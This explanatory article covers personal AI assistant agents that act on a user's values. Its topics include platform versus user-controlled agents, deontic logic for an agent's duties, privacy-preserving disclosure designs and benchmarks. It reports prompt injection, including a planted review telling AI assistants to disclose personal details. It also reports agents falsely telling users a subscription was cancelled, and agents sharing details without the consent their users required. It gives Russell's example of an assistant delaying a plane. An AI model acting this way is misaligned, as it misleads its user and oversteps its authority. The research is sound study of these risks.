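# Personal assistant agents that act on their user's values, and the deontic logic that encodes their duties

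## The idea of one assistant agent per person

A personal assistant agent is software that acts for one person, its user, in dealings with online services and other people's agents. It holds the user's data, makes bookings and purchases, and answers requests for her. In more ambitious versions, it also acts on her own view of right and wrong. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is used because the rules for what the agent must, may and must not do have to be precise enough for a program to check.

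Privacy regulators were already discussing the idea of one assistant agent per person in 1999. Current proposals mostly assume language model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks, such as comparing offers on several websites, with little human input.

### Who deals with whom

Ana, an invented user, wants to join a gym. Her assistant contacts the gym's agent, a program that answers enquiries and signs up members. The gym first needs to verify that the assistant acts for Ana. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a paper on how to describe an individual to an AI system, treats this verification as a condition of the whole design. Ana may own the description of herself that her assistant works from, but it is of little practical use unless other parties' agents can check where it came from and what authority it has.

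Next, Ana and the gym agree on privacy terms. Ordinarily the gym's website would show Ana a privacy policy and she would click to accept it. The *Standard for Machine Readable Privacy Terms* (IEEE, 2026), published by the engineers' professional body, has Ana's agent propose the terms instead. The agent points to one or more standard agreements on a list kept by an independent, non-business body, much as an artist picks a Creative Commons licence. The gym's agent accepts one of them. Both sides then sign electronically, and each keeps a matching record in case of an audit or a dispute. The standard does not cover negotiating the wording.

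The two agents can then exchange data. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), IEEE's guidance on the ethics of autonomous systems, had already used a gym as an example. Most people would share all their medical data with a spouse but would not want to share that much with a gym. The gym may need basic heart or general health information, but it would not want a member's cancer records, which would only expose it to liability. So Ana's assistant sends some facts and holds back others, and the gym's agent answers with an offer.

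An agent's actions can also affect third parties, meaning anyone other than its user, without their agreement. If Ana trains with a friend, her booking also shows where he is on Tuesday evenings. The friend may have an agent of his own. *Puda* (2026), a design for a data agent under its user's control, includes a case in which two friends plan a dinner and their agents propose restaurants based on both friends' tastes. Each friend sets how much their own agent may disclose.

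### Whose agent it is

Usually, one company runs an AI assistant for millions of people, under the company's own rules. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call an assistant a platform agent when a platform company controls it and it serves that company's interests. They propose agent advocates instead, which the user controls and which serve only the user.

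The contrast rests on an older distinction between two kinds of intermediary. A representative acts for one side, as a lawyer should, while a go-between moves back and forth between the sides, as a matchmaker does. Kapoor and his co-authors also ask whose interests the intermediary advances and how far it determines what the two sides can do with each other. They describe today's big platforms as go-betweens that work for themselves and shape the dealings between the two sides. An Airbnb guest can still sometimes bypass the platform by arranging a second visit directly with the owner, but someone who leaves every booking to the platform's agent will have fewer chances to do so.

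An assistant can draw on years of conversations with its user, Ana, and still serve the company that runs it. Those years also give her a reason not to leave, since a rival would have to start from nothing. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) locates bias toward the company in small choices that each look reasonable. When Ana searches for a gym, the assistant might begin with partner gyms, rank a sponsored one slightly higher and pay through the company's own payment service. She could defend every step and still end up at a gym she would not have chosen. According to the paper, a more capable model does not help, because it only gets better at pursuing the platform's objective. The paper proposes separating the roles so that the user sets the objectives and constraints, her agent enforces them, and platforms supply goods and services without controlling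 the decision.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to giving everyone an agent that serves them rather than a platform. A firm that sells agent advocates has the same profit motive as a platform and may change course later. Keeping an agent loyal to its user is an unsolved technical problem, and many people may prefer the convenience of the platform's product. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want public access to capable models that platforms do not own, common protocols and credentials for agents, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out other people's agents. They describe platform agents and agent advocates as the ends of a continuum and argue for moving as far towards the user's end as is feasible. A product sold as "personal" could fall anywhere on that continuum, and judging where requires asking who can change the agent's instructions and who profits from its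 choices.

### From privacy guardian to software exoskeleton

Borking, van Eck and Siepel (1999) asked a similar question in *Intelligent Software Agents*, a joint study for the privacy regulators of the Netherlands and Ontario. They discussed the hope that an agent would be like a trusted personal servant, and pointed out that such a servant needs a detailed profile of its master. In their example, an agent looking for concert tickets for Bob Smith gives out his home address so that the tickets can arrive by post. Smith soon gets offers from music companies, book clubs and travel firms.

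Their main remedy was a filter called the Identity Protector. It stops the agent from collecting personal data without the user's knowledge and consent when placed between the user and the agent, and releases only the data a particular task requires when placed between the agent and the outside world. They also proposed logging everything the agent does and limiting its freedom, with any request beyond those limits going to the user. They worried most about agents that users rent from an organisation instead of owning, an arrangement that anticipated the platform agent by a quarter of a century.

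In separate work on ethics, Rose and Huhns (2001) argued in *Philosophical Agents* that software agents were becoming too complex for people to understand in detail, but that people could still trust agents that followed principles people understood and agreed with. Their example was a team of agents on a NASA mission with seven ranked principles, from not harming the mission (first) to operating efficiently (last). The whole team shared these principles, so the design did not yet give each person an agent with that person's ethics.

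That step is explicit in IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), a project to write a technical standard for a personalised AI whose "ethics, rules and values" the individual controls. The agent was to act as that person's proxy when machines make decisions with other machines. The working group expected to submit its text in August 2018, and the project was authorised until the end of 2021.

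*Ethically Aligned Design* put the recommendation to a wider public. Everyone should have an algorithmic agent that can act as a legal proxy in the digital world, much of the time automatically, in the way an ad blocker works, with a notice to the user when something new comes up. IEEE made six recommendations:

- The user can set complex permissions.
- The agent helps her to foresee the ethical implications of a data exchange.
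- She can override it when a service seems worth the conditions.
- It can compare and assess offers machine to machine.
- Institutions let people bring their own agent.
- Vulnerable people get protection when they grant access.

In the same text, the agent bargains over conditions, asks for payment and withdraws consent after a breach. The privacy-terms standard of 2026 covers much less. It leaves out negotiation and standardises a choice among ready-made contracts. An agent could comply with it fully without any model of its user's morals.

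The fullest version of the moral idea comes from the University of L'Aquila in Italy. In *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen's Ethics and Privacy*, Autili, Di Ruscio and colleagues (2019) started from the complaint that digital systems increasingly make decisions on people's behalf without consulting them. Inverardi, in *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect Ethics and Privacy of Users*, added that regulation and codes of ethics address the companies that build systems, while users can do little more than accept or refuse a system.

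The resulting project, Exosoul, describes a citizen, Aurora, who would wear a "software exoskeleton", a layer of software that blocks or adapts any interaction that her ethics and privacy preferences rule out. One component is active data, in which each piece of data carries code that governs its use and sharing and can make it destroy itself, on the model of programmed cell death. Another is the ethical actuator, which in a self-driving car, for instance, would sit between the program that makes decisions and the machinery that carries them out, and stop commands that the user's ethics exclude. The exoskeleton depends on first learning Aurora's ethics, a problem the project has worked on separately.

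Exosoul also predicts that the shield will move some liability from producers to users, because the system would be acting on ethics the user specified.

### Preferences, values, norms and laws

Writers on these agents tend to group several concepts together. Exosoul refers to "ethics and privacy preferences", and the 2017 project puts ethics, rules and values in one phrase. Ana's case is easier to follow if we distinguish these terms.

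Ana has a preference for training before work, which she would give up for a cheaper evening slot. Privacy is one of her values, meaning something she considers important. It applies to her dealings with the gym, her pharmacy and her colleagues, but the assistant cannot determine from it alone whether the gym may have her resting pulse. Her value system consists of her values and the priorities among them, such as health before privacy when the two compete.

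"Do not pass on the medication list without Ana's consent" is a norm, a rule that makes something obligatory, permitted or forbidden, usually under a condition. Anyone who has the log can check whether the assistant broke this norm. The source of a norm, which may be Ana, a contract or a state, is called its normative authority. A law is a norm with public authority behind it. One example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds the gym whether or not Ana cares about privacy. In 2017, IEEE gave the GDPR as the most pressing practical reason for personal agents, because organisations that could not show how they handle EU citizens' data risked fines of up to four percent of gross revenue.

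Deontic logic works on norms, including laws, so someone has to turn Ana's values into rules before the assistant can use it.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The notation is small. Let p be any sentence, such as "the assistant shows Ana's free hours to her colleagues", and let ¬ stand for "not". Op means that it is obligatory that p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) follows the usual practice of taking obligation as basic and defining prohibition (F) and permission (P) from it:

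- Fp = O¬p. Something is forbidden when it is obligatory that it not happen.
- Pp = ¬O¬p. Something is permitted when it is not obligatory that it not happen.

Permission, written Pp, means only that no duty forbids p. Permission to show Ana's calendar to her colleagues does not by itself give them a claim to see it or oblige the assistant to show it. When neither p nor its opposite is obligatory, p is optional.

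The definitions copy those of necessity and possibility, where "possible" means "not necessarily not". Medieval philosophers had noticed the parallel, and the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew on it in 1951 when he made deontic logic a full branch of symbolic logic. Standard deontic logic (SDL), the best-known system, adds a few axioms to these definitions. The parallel breaks down in one important way, since whatever is necessary is true, but what is obligatory may not happen because agents break their duties.

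Deontic logic is easily confused with deontological ethics, since both names come from the Greek for duty. Alexander and Moore (2024), in *Deontological Ethics*, describe deontology as one kind of moral theory about which choices are required, forbidden or permitted. It competes with other theories. Rose and Huhns say that deontologists put the right before the good, while under teleological theories, such as utilitarianism, an act is right only if it maximises the good. Deontic logic can be used with either kind of theory. Ana's rule about the medication list is Fp whether she thinks leaks are wrong because they break a trust or only because they do harm. Her reason might affect which exceptions she allows, and she would then write different rules in the same notation.

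Deontic logic also covers more than O, P and F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges in Defining Deontic Logic* calls "the logic of obligation, permission, and prohibition" too narrow a definition, because it leaves out acts beyond the call of duty and legal notions such as claims and powers. Ana exercises a power when she consents to a disclosure, because her consent changes what her assistant may do. The three operators can describe the situation before and after she consents, but not the act of changing it.

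### Ana's five rules

Suppose Ana's assistant has five rules. In the table, d stands for "the assistant passes on Ana's medication list without her consent" and t for "the assistant tells Ana on the same day that it has passed on the list". E​ach of the other letters also stands for a statement: e for "there is a medical emergency", g for "the assistant gives the list to the ambulance crew" and s for "the assistant shows colleagues when Ana is free".

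| | Rule | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant must not pass on the medication list without Ana's consent. | Fd, that is, O¬d |
| 2 | If it has done so, it must tell her the same day. | if d, then Ot |
| 3 | If it has not done so, it must not send her such a notice. | if ¬d, then O¬t |
| 4 | In a medical emergency it must give the list to the ambulance crew. | if e, then Og |
| 5 | It may show colleagues when she is free. | Ps |

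The duty to report a leak (rule 2) applies only once the assistant has done what rule 1 forbids. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. Rule 3 prevents false alarms to Ana. The "if" is still in English because it is harder to put into symbols than it looks.

These rules can conflict. If Ana is unconscious and an ambulance crew asks what medication she takes, rule 4 requires the assistant to hand over her medication list, but rule 1 forbids it because she cannot consent. Most people would say at once that the emergency takes priority, but the formulas don't include that priority. If the assistant does share the list, rule 2 requires it to notify Ana the same day that it did so without her consent. Whoever wrote rule 2 was thinking of leaks rather than emergencies, though Ana may well want the notice.

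## How a personal agent could protect privacy, and where it exposes its user

Ana's gym asks for her phone number, her resting pulse and her date of birth. Her assistant sends the phone number, gives a range for the pulse and leaves the date of birth blank. Whether this protects her privacy depends on what privacy means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses.

### Secrecy, control and contextual integrity

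Computer scientists mostly use "privacy" to mean secrecy: nobody can read Ana's data except Ana and the parties she has chosen. *Libertas* (Zhao, Goel and colleagues, 2023), a design for calculating with data that many people keep in separate stores, treats this as too narrow and adds control, a person's say over who may use information about her. *Safeguard Privacy for Minimal Data Collection with Trustworthy Autonomous Agents* (Xu, Dennis and Mustafa, 2024) traces a similar idea to Alan Westin, whose definition from the 1960s concerns what information people share, with whom, when and how.

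Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity in 2004. *Taking Situation-Based Privacy Decisions* (Kökciyan and Yolum, 2022) summarises it as the view that privacy is intact when information flows in the way its context calls for. If Ana's doctor sends her blood pressure readings to a cardiologist, one more person knows them, but the flow follows the norms of medicine. If her gym sells the same readings to an insurer, it breaks the norms under which she shared them, even if clicking "accept" on a long form gave her formal control.

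A personal agent serves control most directly, because it decides each request on Ana's behalf. It serves secrecy only partly, since its job includes giving out some of her data. For contextual integrity, it would also have to know the norms of medicine, sport or work, which Ana's wishes do not include. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), a test of agents that book and buy for their users, replaces these norms with a simple list of the details that each kind of service needs. For example, an airline needs a date of birth, which a restaurant does not, and a gym needs a name, an email address and a phone number.

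### The argument for a personal agent

The privacy argument for giving Ana an agent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ana's profile stays with her.
2. Services see only the answers to particular requests.
3. The assistant decides those requests as Ana would.
4. Services therefore learn less about her, and her consent means more than a click on a form she has not read.

A user can already keep her profile in a personal data store such as Solid, which Zhao and colleagues describe. Her data stays in a place she trusts, and applications ask for access. She decides about each use and can check afterwards who had access. A language model agent makes this harder because the model often runs on its provider's servers, and the provider receives whatever the model reads. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, therefore treat the provider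 as another outside party. They ask users of their system, GAAP, to write "my age" in a request instead of the number, and the software looks up the date of birth without showing it to the model. Ana's profile stays with her only if her assistant keeps it from the model in a similar way.

Limiting services to particular answers gives Ana only partial protection, because she loses control of an answer once she gives it. Zhao and colleagues imagine Uber drivers who keep their payroll data in their own stores and want to know the group's average pay. If they send their figures to one person to work out the average, that person can do anything with them. *Libertas* instead uses secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that computes a joint result without revealing anyone's input. This works for an average, but it doesn't help when a gym needs Ana's actual phone number to call her.

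An assistant's answers can also reveal more together than separately. Xu and colleagues point out that a burglar could use a home address combined with location data showing when someone is out. A fraudster could use a name, a monthly income and daily expenses. A service that asks enough separate questions can rebuild much of the user's profile, so the assistant has to track what it has already disclosed and judge each new request in combination with it.

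It is also unclear what "as Ana would" means. Zhao and colleagues mention the "privacy paradox", a debate about evidence that people's stated privacy preferences may differ from their behaviour. Ana's assistant may repeat habits she regrets if it copies her behaviour, or refuse offers she would have taken if it follows her stated rules. Kökciyan and Yolum's assistant learns from a user's earlier decisions.

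### One disclosure decision, step by step

Kökciyan and Yolum designed their assistant for sensors and other connected devices, which a person may encounter only once. That leaves no time to build trust in a particular device, so the assistant learns how far to trust each kind of situation. In one of their examples, a department store uses sensors that detect whether someone is present to find out when it can manage with fewer staff. The store does not tell visitors how long it keeps the data.

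The assistant first works out what kind of situation it faces. A clustering program has grouped 366 written scenarios into four "contexts": non-personal data such as room temperature, collection of an unspecified kind, collection with a stated benefit to the user, and sensitive data such as faces used for identification. A classifier gives the new situation a weight for each context, and the weights add up to 1.

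Next, the assistant looks at the user's record in each context, which consists of r occasions when she allowed collection and s occasions when she refused. It converts these counts into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which also add up to 1. Uncertainty is high when the record is short or evenly split. Whatever is left after subtracting it, 1 − u, goes to belief and disbelief, with belief receiving the share (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). The score for a context is

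b + αu, where α = |0.6 − d|.

The second term counts part of a context's uncertainty in its favour, and counts less of it as disbelief grows towards 0.6. The assistant multiplies each score by the context's weight, adds up the results and allows the collection if the total is above a threshold, here 0.5.

The table works through the store's sensors for two people. The scores follow from the beliefs and uncertainties that Kökciyan and Yolum report.

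| Context | Weight | First person: allowed / refused | Score | Second person: allowed / refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-personal data | 0.40 | 44 / 4 | 0.84 | 42 / 6 | 0.79 |
| Unspecified collection | 0.36 | 70 / 80 | 0.41 | 48 / 101 | 0.27 |
| Stated benefit | 0.16 | 6 / 8 | 0.39 | 3 / 11 | 0.19 |
| Sensitive data for identification | 0.08 | 13 / 25 | 0.29 | 0 / 38 | 0.05 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.56 | | 0.45 |

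The assistant allowed the sensors for the first person and refused them for the second, and both decisions matched the people's own answers. If it had used only the best-fitting context, which was non-personal data, it would have wrongly allowed the sensors for the second person.

The assistant asks its user to decide when one context has a weight above 0.5 and belief and disbelief in that context are close together. In another example, cameras film an entire library, and nobody knows what the recordings are for or how long they will exist. This falls almost wholly (0.89) under unspecified collection. The second person's belief there was 0.26 and disbelief 0.54, a gap of 0.28, which was below Kökciyan and Yolum's limit of 0.4. The assistant would have refused on its own, but it asked, and this generally cautious person said yes.

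They evaluated the assistant on 25 people who had each judged 14 scenarios in a survey. Since 14 answers are too few to learn from, they added the answers of people with similar privacy concerns to each person's record, 250 in all, and expected this to reduce accuracy somewhat. The table gives their averages with the limit at 0.4. They count every question to the user as a correct decision, which makes sense for judging the user and the assistant together. The last column excludes those cases to show roughly how often the assistant was right when it decided by itself.

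| How much the person shared | People | Accuracy, never asking | Accuracy, asking when unsure | Questions per 14 scenarios | Own decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 66% of scenarios | 5 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 4.8 | 51% |
| 33% to 66% | 16 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 4.3 | 62% |
| Under 33% | 4 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 84% |

These results are weak for an assistant that is supposed to decide as its user would. For the most willing sharers, a program that agreed to everything would have been right more than 66% of the time. Kökciyan and Yolum suggest a lower threshold for such people, which should help. They also conclude that the assistant mostly asks about cases it would have got wrong. Their averages support this for the willing sharers, for whom nearly four of the 4.8 questions prevented a mistake, but not for the most reluctant group, for whom fewer than one of the 4.5 questions did.

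Another risk is that one wrong guess makes the next more likely, because the assistant adds the outcome of each decision to the user's record, even when she had no part in the decision.

Kökciyan and Yolum drew on contextual integrity, but their contexts are groups of similar descriptions with no norms attached, and libraries appear in all four groups. The assistant predicts what its user would accept, but it cannot detect when an information flow she would accept is inappropriate for its setting. The test also used answers to imagined scenarios, so it doesn't show how well the assistant would match what people do in a real shop.

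### A verified agent and a guarded one

An assistant that guesses will sometimes leak data, so Xu and colleagues wanted proof that an agent would keep to its user's privacy requirements. The requirements reflect data minimisation, the GDPR principle that a service should collect only the data it needs. The researchers wrote these requirements as plans for a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that stores its information about the world as "beliefs" and meets its goals by choosing plans from a library. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and an action.

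Their example is a health app that offers workout plans and diet advice and may ask for any of ten details. The agent handles the requests as follows:

- It declines to give marital status, occupation and education, which have nothing to do with fitness.
- It gives an age range in place of the date of birth.
- It declines to give GPS location if the app has also asked for the home address.
- It declines to give body mass index if the app could combine it with date of birth, gender and activity data to infer health risks, which might interest an insurer.
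- It approves everything that no earlier plan covers.

Xu and colleagues then used a model checker, a program that works through every possible course of events in a model. It tested the agent's behaviour against logical formulas for every combination of requests and user knowledge. One formula, which concerns the burglary risk, requires the agent to eventually decline GPS whenever it believes that the app has requested both home address and GPS, and it has neither approved GPS nor substituted something else. Another requires that every GPS request eventually gets a response.

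The exception for GPS data that the agent has already approved leaves a gap. If the app asks for GPS alone, the agent approves under the plans printed for the example, because no earlier plan in the list applies. If the app asks for the home address a week later, the agent approves that too, so the app has both and the formula is still true. An extra plan that refuses the address once GPS has been shared would solve this, but someone has to think of it. The proof shows that the agent acts on its plans given its beliefs, and it assumes that the plans are good and the beliefs accurate. The last plan also fits badly with data minimisation, since it approves any request that nobody foresaw.

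Xu and colleagues leave out conflicts between privacy requirements, though they suggest breaking whichever requirement would do less damage if broken. They also leave out intruders and, because their agent only makes recommendations, what the user finally does. The agent is fast enough in use, answering 100 requests in three seconds. Verification is much slower, and the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of data items.

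GAAP is instead meant to guarantee that the agent passes private data to an outside party only with the user's permission, even if the model makes a mistake or an attacker controls it. An attacker can take control through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to check her in for a flight. The model writes a plan, a short program that lists the calls to make to outside services and refers to her data by name, for instance "date of birth". GAAP runs the plan, labels each private item and gives the same label to anything the plan derives from it. This technique is called information flow control. Before each call, GAAP checks which party would receive which items. If Ana has already allowed or refused that combination, GAAP follows her decision. Otherwise it asks her and stores her answer.

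GAAP also logs what it has disclosed. If Ana later wants to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, the log shows that the airline has her passport number, so GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing that number and checks whether the friend is allowed to have it.

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and none got private data past GAAP. All seven succeeded on some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five of the seven succeeded against each of two other defences, both of which rely on a language model's judgement. On two public test suites, tasks took 188 seconds on average with GAAP instead of 28, and cost 2.9 times as much. On the suite with more unexpected turns, GAAP performed 10% worse than the unprotected agent.

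The guarantee holds only if Ana keeps private data out of her requests and someone checks the descriptions GAAP uses to determine who receives data through each service and what the service may send back. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so a hidden instruction could still make the assistant book the wrong flight as long as no data leaks.

A GAAP permission also specifies less than a norm does, because it pairs a data item with a recipient and leaves out the purpose. If Ana lets the gym have her phone number for booking changes, GAAP will also send it for a prize draw, unless she gave permission for one occasion only. Such a permission also can't express her rule that an ambulance crew may have her medication list only in an emergency. The verified agent's plans can include such conditions.

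GAAP's guarantee also depends on Ana's answers, because GAAP will enforce whatever she approves, even if she hasn't read the request. In a run of 100 tasks, remembering earlier answers cut GAAP's requests to the user from 3.8 per task to 1.5. In one early task, it cut them from 57 to seven.

### The assistant as a source of exposure

Ana's gym has her training times and her pharmacy has her prescriptions, but her assistant has both, along with her rules for keeping them apart. Borking and colleagues worried in 1999 about the detailed profile that such an agent needs, and Xu and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could be worse for privacy than no agent. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) expect people to tell an assistant more as they come to trust it. They count this as an advantage because the assistant can then serve its user better, but it also gives an intruder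 more to find.

GAAP partly addresses this problem, because the model can work for Ana without seeing most of her data. Its guarantee covers a hostile model and services, but not a break-in at the computer where GAAP keeps the data. Without an assistant, much of the same data would be spread across dozens of companies, any of which might have its share stolen. Keeping the data in one place makes a break-in less likely if Ana's computer is better protected than theirs, but more damaging if it happens.

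The assistant's choices can also reveal what Ana cares about. If it answers all of a gym's health questions except the one about pregnancy, the gym may guess why. Xu and colleagues mention that an intruder could read the user's privacy requirements, but a service could also discover some of them by making requests and noting which fail. GAAP prevents one form of this leak. After it stops a call, the plan continues with an error message that GAAP treats as private, so an attacker cannot observe the refusal, though a gym that asks Ana directly will still notice if it gets no answer.

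An assistant can reveal less about Ana by giving a vaguer answer, such as an age range, instead of refusing. A refusal also reveals less if many people refuse the same things, which favours standard privacy terms chosen from a short list. But shared terms reveal less about Ana because they follow her values less closely. The more closely an assistant follows those values, the more an observer can learn about them from its behaviour, so a designer has to trade how closely it follows them against privacy.

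Aguirre and colleagues raise a third objection, that the assistant's supplier may have interests of its own. Doctors, lawyers and therapists owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first, but the makers of Siri and Alexa had no comparable duty to their users. Aguirre and colleagues call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and puts the user's interests first. Kapoor and colleagues have a similar concern about platform agents.

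Aguirre and colleagues argue that if suppliers had to declare their conflicts of interest, they would either bury the declarations in terms of use or show so many that people would dismiss them, as they do with GDPR notices. They want suppliers to design the assistant without clear conflicts and to let users or auditors inspect its goals. They also want the assistant to explain its decisions, keep track of where data came from and who may lawfully have it, and warn its user when an action puts her privacy at risk.

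The supplier's source of income matters most. Aguirre and colleagues argue that it should depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what it does for them. A phone maker could include the assistant in the price of the phone, or users could pay a subscription, though loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who can afford them. Aguirre and colleagues doubt that market pressure would be enough to make assistants loyal, since consumers have often preferred speed and a low price to privacy. Legislation could require loyalty, or consumer protection agencies could treat a disloyal assistant as a deceptive product. Either way, lawyers would have to define a user's "best interest", which the paper admits is difficult.

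A perfectly loyal assistant could also harm third parties. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a man has arranged to have dinner with his wife and with the secretary-general on the same evening, and his assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. One proposed answer is that a loyal assistant should consider other people because its user does, and that it should give their interests some minimum weight whatever the user wants.

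### Consent under pressure from platforms

Even with a loyal supplier, Ana's assistant has to deal with platforms that try to get her data and money. Liu's *SovereignPA-Bench* measures how well agents handle such platforms. The agent deals with a scripted user and a scripted platform in 192 booking situations from 16 areas of life, including gym membership. Each situation has a plain version and nine variants, each changing one thing, such as adding an urgent banner or an extra field on the form. The agent has the user's instructions, a record of her past preferences and 12 personal details. The instructions tell it to share only what the service needs and to ask before sharing two particular details.

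An agent succeeds only if it makes the booking the user would have made, stays within its authority, sends no unnecessary detail, asks for consent where the user wants it to, and truthfully reports what it did. Liu also counts unnecessary questions, because an agent could otherwise score perfectly by asking about everything.

Seventeen open-weight models succeeded in between 2% and 82% of the test scenarios. A simple program that followed the rules succeeded every time without a single unnecessary question, though it worked in a small artificial world with explicit rules. The more successful models also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (a correlation of −0.67), partly because the smallest models got stuck repeating themselves. Some kinds of pressure worked far better than others:

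| What the platform added | What Liu counted | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "recommended" form fields | Episodes sending a detail the service does not need | 2.4% | 58% |
| A review telling AI assistants to include personal details | Episodes in which a requested detail reached the provider | 0.7% | 41% |
| A "sponsored" label on a dearer option | Bookings of that option | 11% | 12% |
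| A scarcity banner and countdown | Bookings of that option | 11% | 14% |

An optional form field was therefore enough to defeat data minimisation in more than half the episodes. Liu did not have people fill in the same forms, so the results do not show whether Ana would do better by herself.

The most common breach was sending a detail without consulting the user, who had asked to be consulted about it. Agents did this in 22% of the plain episodes, which involved no pressure. In 97.9% of such cases across the test, the service needed the detail and the simulated user would have agreed to share it, so the disclosure was appropriate by Liu's list of necessary details. But the user lost her say in the matter, which is the part of privacy that a personal agent is best placed to protect.

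Liu tried some remedies on two of the models. A checklist of the rules in the instructions raised success by nine percentage points on one model and five on the other. A filter that hid optional fields, reviews and advertising labels cut unnecessary sharing from 8.8% to 0.3% on one model and from 9.9% to 2.9% on the other. The filter could not make either model ask for consent, because that duty comes from the user's instructions, not the platform's page.

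The figures have limited scope. Liu tested no closed commercial models and switched off extended reasoning in the models that offer it. The simulated user never tires of questions. Every breach violates an instruction the agent was given, so the test measures obedience to stated rules and does not show whether an agent would work out unstated ones.

Liu also had the agents try to cancel subscriptions while the platform offered discounts and pauses. When the user's instructions ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, agents accepted one in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and three of the models accounted for almost all of these. Across both versions, 440 attempts left the subscription running, and in 184 of these the agent told the user that it had cancelled. Ana might not discover such a mistake until she saw her next bank statement.

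## What it means to represent a person's values

Liu gave the agents in *SovereignPA-Bench* explicit instructions about what to share and when to ask. Ana won't have given her assistant instructions for most of the requests it receives, so it has to work out an answer from the information it has about her. That could be a list of her values, an ordering of them, a set of norms, or a record of how she tends to act.

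### Four ways to hold Ana's values

A list names Ana's values, such as health, privacy and honesty. An ordering also ranks them by priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Norms are rules like Ana's five and need not mention any value. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, so an assistant that works from dispositions stores situations paired with acts.

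Suppose Ana has booked her first session with a trainer. Ten minutes before it starts, the trainer's agent asks Ana's agent for her medication list to plan safe exercises. Ana's phone is off. One of her medicines slows the pulse, which matters for training, but the trainer doesn't need to know about the others.

| What the assistant holds | What bears on the request | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
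| A list of values | Health and privacy both matter to Ana | Finds no ground for choosing, and asks the trainer to wait until she can answer |
| An ordering | Health comes before privacy | Sends the whole list |
| Norms | Rule 1 forbids passing on the list without her consent, and there is no emergency | Sends nothing |
| Dispositions | Ana has twice told instructors about this one medicine and no other | Names the one medicine |

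The ordering leads to the most disclosure because it contains no information about amounts. Sending the whole list helps Ana's health hardly more than naming one medicine, and it reveals much more private information. Rule 1 protects the list, but the trainer doesn't get the one fact he needs. Her past choices give the most sensible answer here, but only because she has been in a similar situation before, and the assistant would have copied a careless choice too.

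Designers can also combine these forms. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that guides people around public places and must decide whom to help first. Each user ranks six dispositions, such as giving precedence to elderly people, from 1 to 5, and the ranks can differ between contexts. The robot adds up the ranks of the dispositions that apply to a person.

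Alice, one of the invented users, gives a weight of 5 to people with health conditions and 3 each to people in a hurry and people with crowd anxiety. If the weights only rank her priorities, someone with a health condition comes first. But the robot adds the weights, so an anxious person in a hurry comes first, by 6 to 5. Alice never said whether two lesser considerations should outweigh a greater one, and the designers decided this for her when they chose the formula.

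### Hard and soft ethics

Reichert and colleagues' robot obeys the law whatever its users prefer. This follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics, which Exosoul also adopted. Hard ethics covers laws and commonly accepted rules of behaviour, and soft ethics covers what a person's own morality adds within those limits. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) quotes Floridi's description of soft ethics as "post-compliance ethics", in which "ought implies may". That is, if Ana's soft ethics makes p obligatory, hard ethics must permit p. She can tell her assistant to refuse every gym that sells data, even though the law lets her join one, but she cannot tell it to give an airline a false date of birth.

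Exosoul lets users personalise only soft ethics. In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) assume respect for the law and say they do not want to tell anyone how to behave within it. Without control over soft ethics, users would have to live by the designers' morality, but if they could also adjust hard ethics, they could order their software to break the law.

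*Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a research roadmap, warns, however, that hard and soft ethics cannot always be separated. For example, the law may require Ana's consent before the gym uses her pulse readings, but whether she gives it depends on her own values. The assistant therefore cannot apply the legal rule without consulting her soft ethics.

Exosoul has also changed what "soft ethics" covers. In the passage that Donati and colleagues quote, it concerns what people ought to do beyond the law. Alfieri and colleagues instead ask for people's "behavioural inclinations" in situations with a moral side. Few people would call an inclination to click "accept all" on every cookie banner part of their ethics.

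### Profiles from personality tests

Exosoul's researchers first tried to find out a user's soft ethics with questionnaires from personality psychology. In *Exosoul* (2022), Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues gave a 15-minute questionnaire to 330 students at the University of L'Aquila and removed 13 outliers, leaving 317 people with an average age of about 20.

The students completed seven scales by rating statements from 1 to 5. Two scales came from a theory of how people differ in moral judgement. They measured idealism, the conviction that one should avoid harming others, and relativism, the view that right and wrong vary with the situation and the society. Four measured personality: honesty-humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and narcissism. The last measured normativism, the weight a person gives to external norms such as law and order.

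The students also reported how often they infringed copyright and how often they violated other people's privacy, for instance by using a friend's photo without permission. They rated their own caution too, for instance whether they read privacy policies before registering.

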